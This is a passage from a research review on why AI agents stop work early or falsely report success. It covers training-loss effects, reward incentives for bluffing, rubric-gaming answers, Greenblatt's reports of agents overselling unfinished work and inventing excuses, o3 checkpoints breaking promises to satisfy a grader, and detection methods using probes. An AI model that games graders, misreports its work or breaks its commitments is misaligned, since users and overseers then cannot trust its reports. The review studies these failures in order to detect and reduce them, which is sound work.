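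An agent with a bias towards length can therefore still stop early. It may write a long closing summary, or explain at length what remains to be done without doing any of it.

The end token can stop a run directly if the model produces it after describing its next step but before writing the tool call. A higher probability of the end token might therefore contribute to the runs described earlier in which agents sent a message when they should have acted, but those studies did not measure that probability.

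*Mitigating the Length-Scaling Tax with Online Distillation* (2026) directly compares length and number of turns for agents that search a collection of documents. A turn is one message from the agent plus the result of any tool call it makes.

| Training | Tasks passed | Average turns | Tokens, easy tasks | Tokens, hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 29.5% | 5.41 | 3,532 | 4,065 |
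| The same, with a length penalty | 22.6% | 4.66 | 2,708 | 3,426 |
| Distillation, first variant | 29.6% | 4.93 | 2,147 | 4,035 |
| Distillation, second variant | 31.7% | 5.66 | 2,715 | 4,140 |

Agents trained with the length penalty took fewer turns and passed fewer tasks, as one would expect if they stopped searching too soon. But shorter outputs did not always mean fewer turns. The second variant of distillation, the paper's own method, shortened outputs on easy tasks by about as much as the penalty did, yet its agents took slightly more turns than those with ordinary training. The comparison covers one benchmark and doesn't show how many failures were premature stops.

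When training on whole runs counts every token equally, longer runs get more weight. *Outcome-Mass Alignment* (Zhang, Huangfu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two attempts at the same simulated household task. One succeeded in 14 turns and 1,663 tokens, and the other failed after 50 turns and 6,446 tokens. With equal token weighting, the failed run gets 79.5% of the weight, so training acts mostly on the agent's choices in that run, including its choices to keep going.

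A second distortion partly offsets this one. If the software counts each run's outcome once per turn, the average score of the two runs is 0.22 instead of 0.5. The success is then 0.78 above the average, while the failure is only 0.22 below it. Correcting only the average puts the failure 0.5 below it, and the failure still has most of the weight because it has more turns. This may explain why that correction alone reduced a small agent's success rate from 73.4% to 38.3%. Correcting the weights as well raised the rate to 82.8%. Zhang and colleagues found mixed effects in a simulated web shop, where failed and successful runs are closer in length. Most of their comparisons used a single random seed. They measured whether agents succeeded, so the results don't show whether the agents became quicker to stop.

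*Training One Model to Master Cross-Level Agentic Actions via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) weights runs differently, using a loss that divides by the number of turns and by the number of tokens in each turn. A penalty of 1 then becomes 0.1 per turn in a failed run of ten turns and 0.02 in one of 50. By the same reasoning as for single answers, this weakens the pressure to end long failed runs early. Knowing that developers trained an agent with "GRPO" is therefore not enough to predict whether the loss will push it to stop earlier or later.

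An agent's behaviour may not change in the direction the loss pushes it, even when that direction is known. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) studied a small model that learned to solve mathematics problems with a tool for running code. Each tool call received credit or blame according to whether the final answer was right, so a call that worked perfectly received blame if the agent later made a mistake. In a group of attempts with both right and wrong answers, blame outweighs credit if the wrong attempts contain more tool-call tokens per turn, for example if they average 40 and the right attempts average 25.

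Giving longer attempts more weight made this worse, turning the overall credit for tool calls from positive to negative in 73.6% of training batches. The rate of tool use stayed broadly stable, and wrong attempts came to contain more calls, although negative credit might be expected to reduce calls and shorten runs. The share of calls that ran successfully fell. Agents were also more likely to call the tool again after a failed call, and these retries may have hidden any tendency to stop using it.

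In one case, a length penalty coincided with fewer turns, and in another, pressure against tool calls didn't reduce their use. The evidence lacks a comparison that changes only how the loss treats length, with the same tasks and rewards, and records how many messages agents send, how often they stop prematurely and what they then report. It would take less compute to apply Lee's method to a trained agent, by lowering the end token's score slightly and counting how many premature stops disappear. Researchers would also have to repeat both tests on larger models, since most of the experiments in this section used models far smaller than the agents in Multi-step SWE.

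### When an ending is a by-product of the loss

If a developer subtracts points for every 100 tokens, training rewards brevity. A model that then ends early may have learned a penalty for further work, like agent A's. Dividing the loss by output length, or handling padding incorrectly, leaves the reward for every output unchanged and alters only how strongly the model learns from each one. If fixing either of these changes when a model ends its output, the way the loss was calculated at least partly explains when the model ended before the fix.

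The long wrong answers under GRPO are the best example of a by-product of training. Dr. GRPO rewarded right and wrong answers the same way GRPO did but produced much shorter wrong answers, so the length of GRPO's wrong answers is poor evidence that the model expected further reasoning to help. No comparable experiment exists for premature stops by coding agents. Some of those stops could plausibly be by-products too, particularly if stopping depends on how much the agent has written rather than on the state of the code.

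The origin of a model's tendency to stop doesn't determine how the trained model uses it. An accident of the training loss could leave the model with a fixed habit of stopping, or with a penalty on continuing that it weighs against what more work would achieve. An experimenter could distinguish the two by making the code visibly worse at the same point in the run, as described earlier. Stopping out of fixed habit is weak evidence of which outcomes the agent prefers.

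A change in the chance that a model ends its output can explain when an agent stopped, as can a penalty for further work, but neither can explain why the agent falsely reported success.

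## When training rewards the appearance of success

An agent may learn to report success falsely because such reports raised its score in training. On many training tasks, the grader is a person or another language model that reads the agent's report and can check only part of the work.

### What a false claim earns

Suppose that an agent in training has left a task unfinished and knows it. If it reports that the task is done, the grader accepts the claim with probability *q* and awards 1 point. If the grader catches the false claim, it deducts *p* points. (Earlier, *p* stood for a probability, but here it is a penalty.) An honest admission earns *a* points. The false claim earns more on average when

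*q* − (1 − *q*)*p* > *a*.

Suppose a false claim of success has a 0.4 chance (*q*) of being accepted and earning a reward of 1, while admitting the gap earns 0.2 (*a*). With no penalty, the false claim earns 0.4 on average, twice as much as the admission. If a false claim that is caught loses 0.5, the average falls to 0.4 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.1, so admitting the gap earns more. The two options earn the same when the penalty is one third.

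Agents are often unsure whether they have finished, and it then takes a larger penalty to deter them from claiming that they have. The table uses the same *q* and *a*. It assumes that a true claim earns 1 and that an admission earns 0.2 even if the work turns out to be complete.

| Penalty | Average reward for a claim the agent knows is false | Claiming pays if the chance that the work is complete is above |
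|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 1 | −0.20 | 0.33 |
| 2 | −0.80 | 0.56 |
| 5 | −2.60 | 0.78 |

With a penalty of 0.5, an agent that is only 12.5% sure its work is complete still earns more by claiming success. A penalty of 5 prevents this, but it also gives an agent that is 75% sure a reason to report failure.

A developer could instead raise *a*, the reward for admissions, but the agent would then have reason to give up on more tasks without trying. Suppose that attempting a task loses the agent 0.1 points and that it always admits failure when it fails. With *a* at 0.2, the attempt is worthwhile if the chance of success is above 0.125. With *a* at 0.6, the chance has to be above 0.25.

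When hidden tests alone set the score on a coding task, the agent's report doesn't affect its reward, so training on that task doesn't directly favor claiming success over admitting failure. A habit of claiming success would have to come from elsewhere, such as imitation or other tasks where the grader reads the report.

The inequality describes the reward, and training on that reward could produce several different objectives. An agent that seeks acceptance, like agent B, makes the false claims that earn reward. An overconfident agent, like agent C, also makes these claims, because training that rewards confident reports also rewards the overestimates that lead to them.

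### When a bluff pays more than an honest attempt

In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained small language models under rewards of this kind and predicted when the models would learn to bluff. In one task, the model judges whether a Python function is correct. If it answers "buggy", it must also give an input on which the function fails. A program checks the input, and the model receives a reward of *r* if the function does fail on it and nothing otherwise. If the model answers "correct", it receives *b* without any check, so it is rewarded even when it bluffs by calling a buggy function correct.

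This corresponds to a grader that never catches a false claim, so only the sizes of the rewards matter. If the model's inputs work in a share *s* of its attempts, the average reward for an honest attempt on a buggy function is *sr*. With *r* at 1 and *s* at 0.6, that average is 0.6, which is more than the reward for a bluff, *b*, if *b* is 0.5, but less if *b* is 0.7. GRPO strengthens answers that score above their group's average, so the simplest prediction is that a model stays honest if *sr*/*b* is above 1.

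The researchers tested this prediction in seven conditions, using code, logic puzzles and school mathematics. They measured honesty as the share of buggy functions that the model labeled buggy, or the equivalent in the other tasks. Every run that started with a ratio above 1 ended with honesty above 20%.

Some runs that started just below 1 also stayed honest, because the model got better at the task during training. The clearest evidence comes from puzzles in which a 3-billion-parameter model decided whether a statement followed from given facts and rules. Bottman and Oblomkov compared rewarding honest attempts that passed a check with rewarding honest attempts at random, at the starting model's success rate. Both methods gave honest attempts the same average reward at first, but only the reward based on checking increased as the attempts improved.

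At a starting ratio of 0.95, honesty fell to between 6% and 48% in the four runs with the checker, then recovered to between 68% and 85%. The model's success rate had risen from 0.77 to about 0.86, which lifted the ratio above 1. Honesty collapsed in all four lottery runs. A model can therefore learn to bluff because it isn't yet good enough at the task. If a grader can't distinguish valid attempts from invalid ones, it rewards both equally, as the lottery did, and the model can't recover by getting better at the task.

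Training on correct functions added to the pressure to bluff. As the model learned to answer "correct" for those functions, it also gave that answer more often for buggy ones. In one coding model that started at a ratio of 1.25, the share of buggy functions it called buggy had fallen to 26% after ten steps. When the researchers trained the model on buggy functions alone, the share was 92%, but by step 30 that model no longer called any correct function correct.

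Rewarding honest verdicts too heavily caused a similar problem. Before training, the two coding models recognized 80% and 74% of correct functions as correct. After 100 steps at a ratio of 2, the figures were 79% and 78%, but at a ratio of 3, they were only 45% and 52%. The higher reward had made the models more likely to report a fault whether or not there was one.

In the mathematics condition, too large a penalty for wrong answers taught the model to give up. A right answer earned 1, "I don't know" earned 0 and a wrong answer incurred a penalty. The starting model got about 70% of its answers right, so the predicted limit on the penalty was 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3. The published ratios imply that the model kept answering at a penalty of about 3, slightly above this limit. At about 9, it learned to answer "I don't know" to most problems, including many it could have solved.

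Bottman and Oblomkov suggest giving a large reward for checked attempts at first and reducing it once the model has improved. They tried this on the harder logic puzzles, with three runs of each kind. At the lower reward, models that had first trained on checked answers alone stayed at least 67% honest. Models that trained at the lower reward from the start fell to between 4% and 15% honest, then recovered only partly.

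The researchers also examined ten models whose honesty had collapsed on the easier puzzles. Before the reinforcement learning, they had fitted a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, to detect whether a statement followed from the facts. After the collapse, when given one statement that followed and one that did not, the probe still ranked them correctly 92% to 99% of the time. Bottman and Oblomkov conclude that the models still represented the truth and were bluffing. But with its original cut-off, the probe now classed 55% to 98% of the statements that did not follow as following, as the models' answers did. The activations had shifted along with the answers, so it is less clear that the models represented their answers as false.

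The largest of these models had 3.8 billion parameters, training lasted at most 200 steps, and many of the results rest on one or two runs. The researchers also deliberately rewarded bluffs. The experiments support the mechanism but don't show how often it operates when companies train large agents.

### Answers that claim to meet the criteria

Training can also reward false claims unintentionally. In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained small models to answer science questions and scored the answers against a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. A language-model judge decided whether each answer met each criterion. The models in training did not see the rubric.

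The researchers prepared two models for reinforcement learning in different ways. One model imitated complete answers written by a stronger teacher model that had seen the rubric. The other wrote its own answers while the teacher guided its choice of each token. Both models then went through reinforcement learning with the same judge.

After 600 steps, a keyword search flagged 75.2% of the imitating model's answers, and 1.7% of the other model's, for mentioning the rubric or describing their own correctness, structure or length. On a question that asked for a derivation in statistical physics, the imitating model's answer described a derivation without giving one, and included statements that it was "at least 7000 words long" and met the rubric's criteria. The judge gave it full marks, and gave 0.648 to an answer from the other model that contained formulas.

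The researchers then had the judge regrade the flagged answers, with an instruction not to give credit for such claims alone. The imitating model's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404, an average loss of about 0.57 per flagged answer. The other model's average fell only from 0.894 to 0.889, but the judge regraded too few of its answers for the average to change much.

Wang and colleagues suspect that the model first picked up such claims by imitating its teacher. The teacher was instructed to maximize its rubric score, so its answers may have included claims of compliance. Reinforcement learning would then have strengthened the habit whenever the claims misled the judge. In a separate run without that instruction, the model instead learned to write outlines that earned credit without the required content.

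The model that learned from its own answers seldom made these claims, although the same judge scored it, so a judge that accepts false claims was not enough to produce them. Reinforcement learning strengthens what a model already writes at least occasionally. The claim-or-admit calculation therefore predicts which report training will favour only if the model sometimes writes both kinds.

A reply to Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* gives another small example, a model playing a word game in which pairs of words must appear together in a common phrase. The model learns to score points by insisting that its phrases are common when they aren't, and it usually doesn't mention this in its written reasoning.

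### Greenblatt's argument

In that post, which Redwood Research published in April 2026, Ryan Greenblatt argues that similar incentives have shaped widely used agents. He infers apparent-success-seeking from several patterns he saw while working with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6.

He begins with agents that oversell unfinished work. Their reports often contain long lists of what they did, sometimes with check marks, and omit or play down what they didn't do. He once had an agent set up new development machines with an existing script. The script printed errors showing that it had failed, but the agent said the task was done. When he asked about it later, the agent knew of the failure. An agent could also write a false report because it misjudged its work, but this one already had evidence of the failure in its record.

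The parts that agents skip tend to be hard to do and hard for a program to check. Greenblatt also found that agents often relaxed the constraints of a hard task, sometimes without saying so, and solved an easier problem that was useless to him. He guesses that training rewarded agents for leaving out parts where a failure would be obvious, and for not mentioning the omission. In the calculation, a grader is more likely to accept a report with a missing part than one with a part that visibly fails. But tasks that are hard to check are often also hard to do, so limited skill could produce much of this pattern.

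Agents usually admit a gap as soon as someone asks. In one of Redwood Research's examples, agents built questions meant to take several steps to answer, but each question gave away the result of one step. When Greenblatt asked to see some of the data, the agent showed him a neatly formatted sample and mentioned no problem. It named the flaw immediately when he asked whether there were any issues. Another agent merged several solutions to a task and described how they differed, but it did not say clearly that one of them was cheating until he asked.

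These admissions can be consistent with apparent-success-seeking. An agent that wants to look successful has a reason to deny the gap, but a direct question suggests that the user is about to check. If this lowers *q* from 0.4 to 0.1, an admission worth 0.2 earns more than a false claim, even without a penalty. The question may instead have prompted the agents to check their work for the first time. Either way, they could recognize the gap.

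Finally, agents make excuses instead of finishing the work. They invented time constraints and defended experiments and datasets that did not do what Greenblatt had asked, for example by calling them controls. These excuses often satisfied AI reviewers. The agents were much more responsive to a human user than to those reviewers, even when the user only hinted that something was missing. If the agents had just been mistaken about the work, it should have mattered less who corrected them. But developers also train models to follow users' wishes, which could explain the difference.

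In a post featured on the forum LessWrong, Greenblatt writes that the main cause is probably poor grading of hard-to-check tasks in reinforcement learning. Training can favour real success over apparent success only if the grader can tell them apart, and looking successful usually takes less work than succeeding.

His experience with AI reviewers suggests that graders may often fail to tell them apart. Runs that cheated and overstated their results accomplished less but looked better to reviewers, and reviewers occasionally missed the type of cheating they were instructed to find. If the graders in Anthropic's training resemble his reviewers, *q* could be high on such tasks. He infers this from the models' behavior, not from records of their training.

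In the Redwood Research account, the researcher acknowledges that he is relying on his own experience, mainly with two models, and guessing about what drives them. He suspects a disorganized mix of tendencies that scored well in training, together with motivated reasoning. He does not think the models have a coherent hidden goal or are deliberately sabotaging his work. Apparent success can still be a learned objective in the sense that an agent's choices promote it, even if no part of the model represents it as a goal.

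### Skill, self-checking and imitation

A reader of Redwood Research's site asked how Greenblatt distinguishes an agent that misrepresents its work from one that can't assess it. Limited skill explains why work is unfinished, but not why the agent calls it finished. Poor checking can explain both. Some of Greenblatt's observations support this explanation, because agents also failed to point out cheating by other agents, even though staying silent didn't make their own work look better. Poor checking is a reasonable explanation for the flawed dataset, but a weaker one for the failed script, where the agent only had to repeat what the script had printed.

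The context limits described earlier may explain why Opus 4.5 hurried to finish. They don't explain why it never said that it had hurried.

Imitation of human reports is harder to rule out, because models learn to write largely from human text and people also tend to emphasize their successes. One reply to Redwood Research's post notes that people in large organizations hide mistakes too, and suggests a similar cause, since looking competent helps them get hired and promoted. If imitation were the only cause in models, the tendency should not grow during reinforcement learning. It did grow in the rubric study, but Greenblatt had no comparable measurements for the Claude models.

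The head of a security company said that when agents searched a customer's code and found no real problem, they reported things that weren't problems, such as missing authentication on a service that was never meant to have any. Laziness doesn't seem to explain this, since an agent trying to save effort could have reported that it found nothing. The agents may have learned that graders reward findings, although they could also have inferred from being asked to look for problems that some existed.

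### How others responded

Other users recognized the behaviour. One wrote, in a LessWrong reply to Redwood Research's post, that several times a week Opus 4.6 broke a test and then called the failure pre-existing, almost always without checking. According to this user, the model also rejected the right fix as too large or slow and made a temporary repair instead. When the user insisted, it made the proper fix, usually in less time than the temporary repair had taken, so its objection was wrong, though it may have been an honest mistake.

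The most detailed objection came from an employee of an AI company who sometimes calls current models "pretty aligned". He accepted Greenblatt's observations and thought such failures were more common than he had previously believed. But he argued that current models do not scheme against their developers or work out how to exploit their training process, and that many researchers had once thought models this capable might. He attributed the failures in the post to learned heuristics, which he considered easier to detect and less dangerous than strategic deception.

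Greenblatt agreed with much of this. He was less sure that no model exploits its training, because some OpenAI models had reasoned about how to satisfy their grader. He also found the absence of scheming only modestly reassuring, since he estimated in hindsight that he would have given scheming about a 2% chance at this level of capability.

Another reply in the discussion of Redwood Research's post argued that Greenblatt had been too cautious. It claimed that the models are trying as hard as they can to do what training would have rewarded, and that there is no need to explain their behavior by a jumble of unconscious tendencies. Both accounts fit the cases in the post, but they predict different behavior when an agent's beliefs about its grader change.

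Participants in the discussion of Redwood Research's post also disagreed about whether models always admit problems when asked. One described a case from Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.7, in which a user asked Claude Mythos Preview why a subtask was taking so long. The model had never started it, but it made up technical details and said that checking would cause further delay. The card took its examples from several versions of the model, so the released version may not have behaved this way. Another participant quoted the card for Mythos Preview itself, which reports a very low rate of such behaviour in earlier versions and no clear cases in the final one.

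### Predictions for the following year

Greenblatt gave about a 70% chance that within a year the problems he described would be greatly reduced, or at least no longer among the main obstacles to the models' usefulness. He gave about a 45% chance that they would almost disappear. Both estimates are for tasks as demanding for future models as his were for Opus 4.5 and 4.6, so better results on a fixed set of tasks would not show whether he was right. He also thought it very likely that similar problems would persist on work whose quality experts dispute. One reason, according to the LessWrong summary of Redwood Research's post, is that companies mostly fix the faults that customers can identify.

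Days after the post appeared, one user reported that Opus 4.7 was less likely to do only part of a task. At least a month before the post, the same user had heard from a supplier of Anthropic's training environments about new rules meant to prevent some of these behaviours. If those rules caused the improvement, that would support Greenblatt's view that training incentives are to blame. But the account is second-hand, and the new model may have differed in many other ways.

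The year ends in April 2027, and the evidence from later models is mixed so far. Opus 5.5 named a specific problem in most of its failed steps in Multi-step SWE, but Opus 5 often falsely claimed a complete review in OverclaimBench.

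## Experiments that separate one objective from another

An experiment can separate two objectives only if it changes something about which they predict different behavior. Suppose a trained habit and a desire for the grader's acceptance both predict that an agent will stop in 80% of its runs. Watching more runs won't give us evidence for one explanation over the other. Now suppose we convince the agent that its grader has become strict. The habit still predicts stops in 80% of runs, but the desire for acceptance predicts only 30%. If the agent then stops in three runs out of ten, that result is about 340 times as likely under the desire for acceptance as under the habit.

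Many of the comparisons so far changed several things at once. In the telecom domain of Advani's study, where only 3% of failures were false successes, the customer's checks both corrected the agent's mistakes and gave it a reason to expect scrutiny. The stricter instructions in ImpossibleBench changed both what the user asked for and what the agent could expect a grader to accept.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

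*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) changed models' beliefs about their graders and recorded how the models' behaviour changed. The paper defines *reward-seeking* as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards.

They changed these beliefs through extra training instead of stating them in the prompt. The beliefs were false and often odd, so a model reading them in a prompt would probably have doubted them and might also have recognised the prompt as a test.

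For each belief, a language model wrote about 4,600 documents, such as memos, news articles and papers, set in a world where the belief is true. One set might describe a grader that rewards a certain coding style, and another might describe users who prefer the opposite style. The researchers trained one copy of the model being tested on both sets and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped, then gave both copies the same tasks. The documents describe each party's preferences but never show an AI acting on them, so the model had no behaviour to imitate.

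The method needs documents that describe two parties with opposite preferences. In early trials the documents described only one party, and the results were misleading. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law favoured a certain style, concluded that the leadership must endorse EU law, and adopted the style. A model that wants to please users could similarly reason that users must like whatever the grader likes.

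Let R₁ be how often a behaviour occurs in the copy that believes the grader wants it and the rival party doesn't, and R₂ how often it occurs in the copy with the preferences swapped. The measure is a difference in log-odds:

gap = ln(R₁ / (1 − R₁)) − ln(R₂ / (1 − R₂)).

The gap is positive if the model favors the grader, negative if it favors the rival, and near zero if it responds equally to both or to neither.

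Højmark and colleagues applied the method to checkpoints (copies of a model saved partway through training) from a reinforcement learning run intended to make OpenAI's o3 more capable. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool. It must then choose between keeping the promise and completing a coding assignment. The table shows how often it broke the promise, with the gap calculated from the published rates.

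| Checkpoint | Grader wants completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader wants honesty, leadership wants completion | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.75 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The pattern would have been reversed if the late checkpoint had mainly followed OpenAI's leadership, and there would have been no gap if it had simply had a fixed habit of breaking promises. Without any of the documents, the late checkpoint broke its promise about as often as the copy that believed the grader wanted completion, so it may already have been acting as if completion was what counted. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents made broken promises less common, perhaps because so many of them discussed honesty.

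The late checkpoint also had a much larger gap than the early one on a second task, in which the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified a regulatory report.

A broader comparison used harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. It tested every pairing of four parties, which were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. On average, over 14 sets of tasks, the gaps in the grader's favour grew between the early and late checkpoints, while the gaps among the other three parties changed little. If later checkpoints had simply absorbed the documents better, all the gaps should have grown. However, the growth in the grader's favour was smaller and less certain on two of the four main sets of tasks.

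To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to please graders, users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. On short Python problems, the method identified the right party every time. On the other three sets of tasks, the version trained to please users still slightly favoured the grader over users. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that version, since the original model already favoured the grader. The result still suggests that comparing two versions of one model is safer than drawing strong conclusions from a single gap.

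They also tested models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tests. For one choice of style, the average shift towards the grader's preference was 86 percentage points in the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b and 33 in the original. For Kimi K2.5, it was 15 points in the cheating version and 2 in the original.

The results come from a single training run. The o3 checkpoints had no safety training, so the results don't show how the released model would behave. Models also sometimes failed to apply the new beliefs in complex tasks, even when they could state them when asked directly. A gap close to zero may mean that the model isn't reward-seeking or that the training on documents didn't work.

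The promise task also doesn't test a free decision to stop. The model could end the run by reporting that it couldn't finish within the rules, but the experiment measured only whether it broke its promise. To study stopping, researchers could write one set of documents saying that graders read only the final report while users want working code, and a second set with these preferences swapped. An agent that seeks the grader's acceptance should stop early more often after reading the first set, and one that follows users should do so after reading the second. An agent that values correct code for its own sake shouldn't change when it stops after reading either set.

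### Changing the evidence in front of the agent

An agent that stops too soon because it is mistaken about its work should respond to better evidence. Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues tested this in *Claim Laundering* (2026) on models that make an agent's routine decisions. Each model reads the goal, the agent's record and the current state of the environment, then assigns a probability to each of a few options, such as stopping or continuing.

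One study compared matched versions of each situation that differed in either what the environment showed or what the agent's record contained. On phone tasks, one model, decider-4b, was about three times as likely to declare the task complete when the record included an action that had no effect. Adding a false note that the action had succeeded roughly doubled that probability, but a screen showing that the action had worked raised it by only about 5%. With the false note in the record, the four main models stopped, moved on or made a purchase after 53% to 100% of failed steps, depending on the model and the type of task.

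False notes can arise without an experimenter writing them. When another language model summarised failed steps on the phone tasks, 39% of its summaries described the step as successful, although the model had been given the unchanged screen. Three decision models declared the task complete in 77% to 94% of cases after these false summaries, compared with 26% to 48% after accurate summaries of failed steps.

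A model that relies on its notes more than the screen will stop too early under almost any objective. Training for these decisions probably didn't create the bias, because the untuned model that two of the decision models were built on already responded more to the claim of success than to the screen. But these are specialised models choosing from a list, and an agent that reasons at length may weigh its evidence differently. In Chen and colleagues' VIGIL benchmark, extra signals about failed actions did change how often agents falsely reported success.

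### Requiring evidence before a run can end

A developer can also require evidence before the agent can end its run. Liu (2026), in *When May an Agent Stop?*, tested a harness in which the agent must submit a certificate with its answer. The certificate lists each part of the answer, the recorded tool results that support it and the calculation that connects them. A program checks that the tool calls succeeded, that the results concern the right subject and dates, and that repeating the calculation gives the same value. If a check fails, the harness gives the reasons and the run continues.

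Liu compared this gate with an existing controller with more permissive rules. The main comparison used 22 synthetic tasks that involved looking up and combining data. For each task, agents started three times with all the evidence they needed and three times with some of it missing. The published totals imply the following outcomes.

| Start | Outcome | Existing controller | Certificate required |
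|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence complete | Completed with support | 66 | 66 |
| Something missing | Completed with support | 26 | 31 |
| Something missing | Stopped without support | 40 | 0 |
| Something missing | Never completed | 0 | 35 |

The gate prevented all the unsupported stops, but most of the affected runs ended without a completed answer rather than with a supported one. This is still better for a user who would have trusted the unsupported answer. On average, the gate added 0.90 decisions, about 4,650 tokens and a quarter of a cent per run.

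The gate rejects the kind of stop that the experiment counts, so the score of zero is not very surprising. Liu also cautions that the faults in the tasks were designed at least partly to match the gate's checks. The certificate shows only that the record supports the answer, so a certified answer can still be wrong if the record is wrong or the requirements omit something important.

A successful gate reveals little about the agent's objective because the harness now makes the final decision. Agents have to supply the evidence whether they care about correct answers, care only about acceptance, or are overconfident. The gate is useful to a developer because it makes these agents behave alike, but that also makes them harder to tell apart.

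The agent's response to a refusal could be more informative. In 18 of the runs that started with something missing, the agent repaired the gap after a refusal, and it completed 17 of them with support. An overconfident agent would do this because the refusal exposed its mistake, while an acceptance-seeking agent would do it to get past the checker. To tell the two apart, an experimenter could remove the gate after the first refusal and tell the agent that nobody will check its evidence again. The overconfident agent would still have reason to repair the gap.

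### Looking for signs of completion in activations

An agent that believes its work is complete can behave just like one that knows it isn't. Researchers have tried to tell the two apart with linear probes, such as Bottman and Oblomkov's.

Such probes can predict success before a model starts writing. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) describes one that reads the activations once the model has seen a programming problem. Over 444 problems, its AUROC for predicting whether the code would pass was 0.88, compared with 0.66 for a prediction based on prompt length. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) also reports that activations before writing can predict success, but suggests that the signal may become harder to read when models reason at length.

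These probes can't distinguish a good run from a bad one on the same problem. If the prompt is the same, the activations before the model starts writing are the same too, so the probe gives every attempt the same score. The score probably reflects something like how hard the problem is for the model.

*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) shows how pooling runs from different tasks can make a failure predictor look better than it is. In the paper's example, an agent attempts two tasks ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. A predictor gives each run its task's failure rate, ignoring what happened in the run. Of the 100 possible pairs of a failed and a successful run, 81 compare a failure on the hard task with a success on the easy one, and the predictor ranks all of these correctly.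 Its AUROC is 0.90 over all 20 runs but 0.50 within either task, which is no better than guessing.

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues compared runs of the same task by the same model in real collections, and early warning systems scored only about 0.50 to 0.55. Activation probes were also weak early in a run, but prediction improved later, which is more promising for a probe that reads activations when the agent stops.

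Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues probed their models at the moment of decision. In phone tasks where the record always claimed success, the models' outputs barely distinguished steps that had worked from steps that had failed, with AUROCs of 0.51 to 0.61, while probes scored 0.74 to 0.79. In the simulated household and the web shop, probes scored 1.00, but so did a classifier that read only the input text, so those scores are weak evidence of what the models had worked out.

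The phone results show that the models' activations contained information about failure that their decisions mostly didn't use, but not that the models believed the step had failed and concealed it. The researchers also tested what influences the decision by copying activations from one version of a situation into another. The record's influence grew in the later layers.

When the researchers used a probe to veto unsupported decisions, live agents completed more tasks in all three settings. The gain was largest in the household tasks, at 18.7 percentage points. But the researchers claim an advantage over random vetoes only in the web shop and a phone simulator, so the household agents may have benefited mainly from committing to decisions less readily.

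Researchers could run a coding agent repeatedly on the same task and compare runs where it truthfully reported success with runs where it falsely did, choosing runs with similar final reports. If a probe trained on other tasks could distinguish the two groups, the agent had information about the failure when it claimed success. Researchers would then have to strengthen that signal artificially and see whether the agent admitted the failure. Højmark and colleagues cite a similar test by Anthropic on Claude Fable 5, in which suppressing the model's representation of its grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward in training.

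### Inferring a reward from a model's choices

Inverse reinforcement learning takes a statistical approach and looks for a reward that would explain a model's choices. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, compare a model's answers before and after training. They assume that training made each answer more or less likely according to its reward. Then, for a given prompt,

reward of an answer = β × ln(probability after training / probability before training) + a constant,

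where β reflects how strongly training kept the model close to its starting point.

Suppose an agent stopped at a certain point in 20% of runs before training and 60% after. The probability of stopping has tripled and the probability of continuing has halved, so under the formula the reward for stopping exceeds the reward for continuing by β × (ln 3 + ln 2), or about 1.8β. Because the method expresses any change in behaviour as a reward, we would get the same number whether training had rewarded correct code, a convincing report or a short run. We would also get it if the change were a by-product of how the loss handled length.

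Beigi and colleagues tested their method on models trained with five known reward models. The rankings it recovered correlated with the true ones at 0.81 to 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement. New models trained on the recovered rewards won 46% to 49% of comparisons with the originals, so the two groups behaved similarly. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that several rewards can produce the same behaviour, but say they need only one that explains the change. To find the parts of a reward that encourage cheating, they also need about 100 to 500 known examples of cheating.

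Joselowitz and colleagues found the same ambiguity when they reconstructed the reward that had made small models less toxic. Eight of their 60 candidate reward models performed about equally well but gave different weight to penalising toxic text and rewarding harmless text. The researchers regard this as a strength because a developer can choose the version that suits a given purpose, but it leaves open what the original model values.

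Adding difficult cases can narrow the range of possible rewards. *Learning from Failures* (2025) focuses on pairs of answers that the reconstructed reward ranks wrongly or can't clearly separate, and claims that this rules out some false candidates. But a pair helps only if the remaining candidates rank its two answers differently. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) says that an agent's behaviour also doesn't fully reveal its beliefs about how the world works. It therefore tries to work out which actions remain possible in a new situation without assuming one set of beliefs.

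Analysts can get a more definite answer by assuming which aims the model is weighing. In *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-Offs in Language Models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used a theory of polite speech in which a speaker weighs three aims: being informative, being kind, and appearing to balance the two in a certain way. They estimated the weight of each aim from models' answers to questions such as what to say about a friend's bad cake. When a prompt told a model to be informative or kind, the weights generally moved as expected. A similar analysis of agents' final reports might separate informing the user from appearing informative. The estimated weights would describe an agent's objective only if the agent chose its reports by balancing those aims.

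### What stated reasoning can add

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and reading it can suggest explanations that nobody had thought to test. Højmark and colleagues read such reasoning and discovered the problem with describing only one party's preference. A late o3 checkpoint wrote in its reasoning that the grader would mark an honest admission as a failure, and then planned to break its promise.

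Models often act without stating a reason. On tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, the early and late o3 checkpoints discussed their grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts but acted to satisfy it in 39% to 42%, so in at least some transcripts they acted to satisfy the grader without discussing it.

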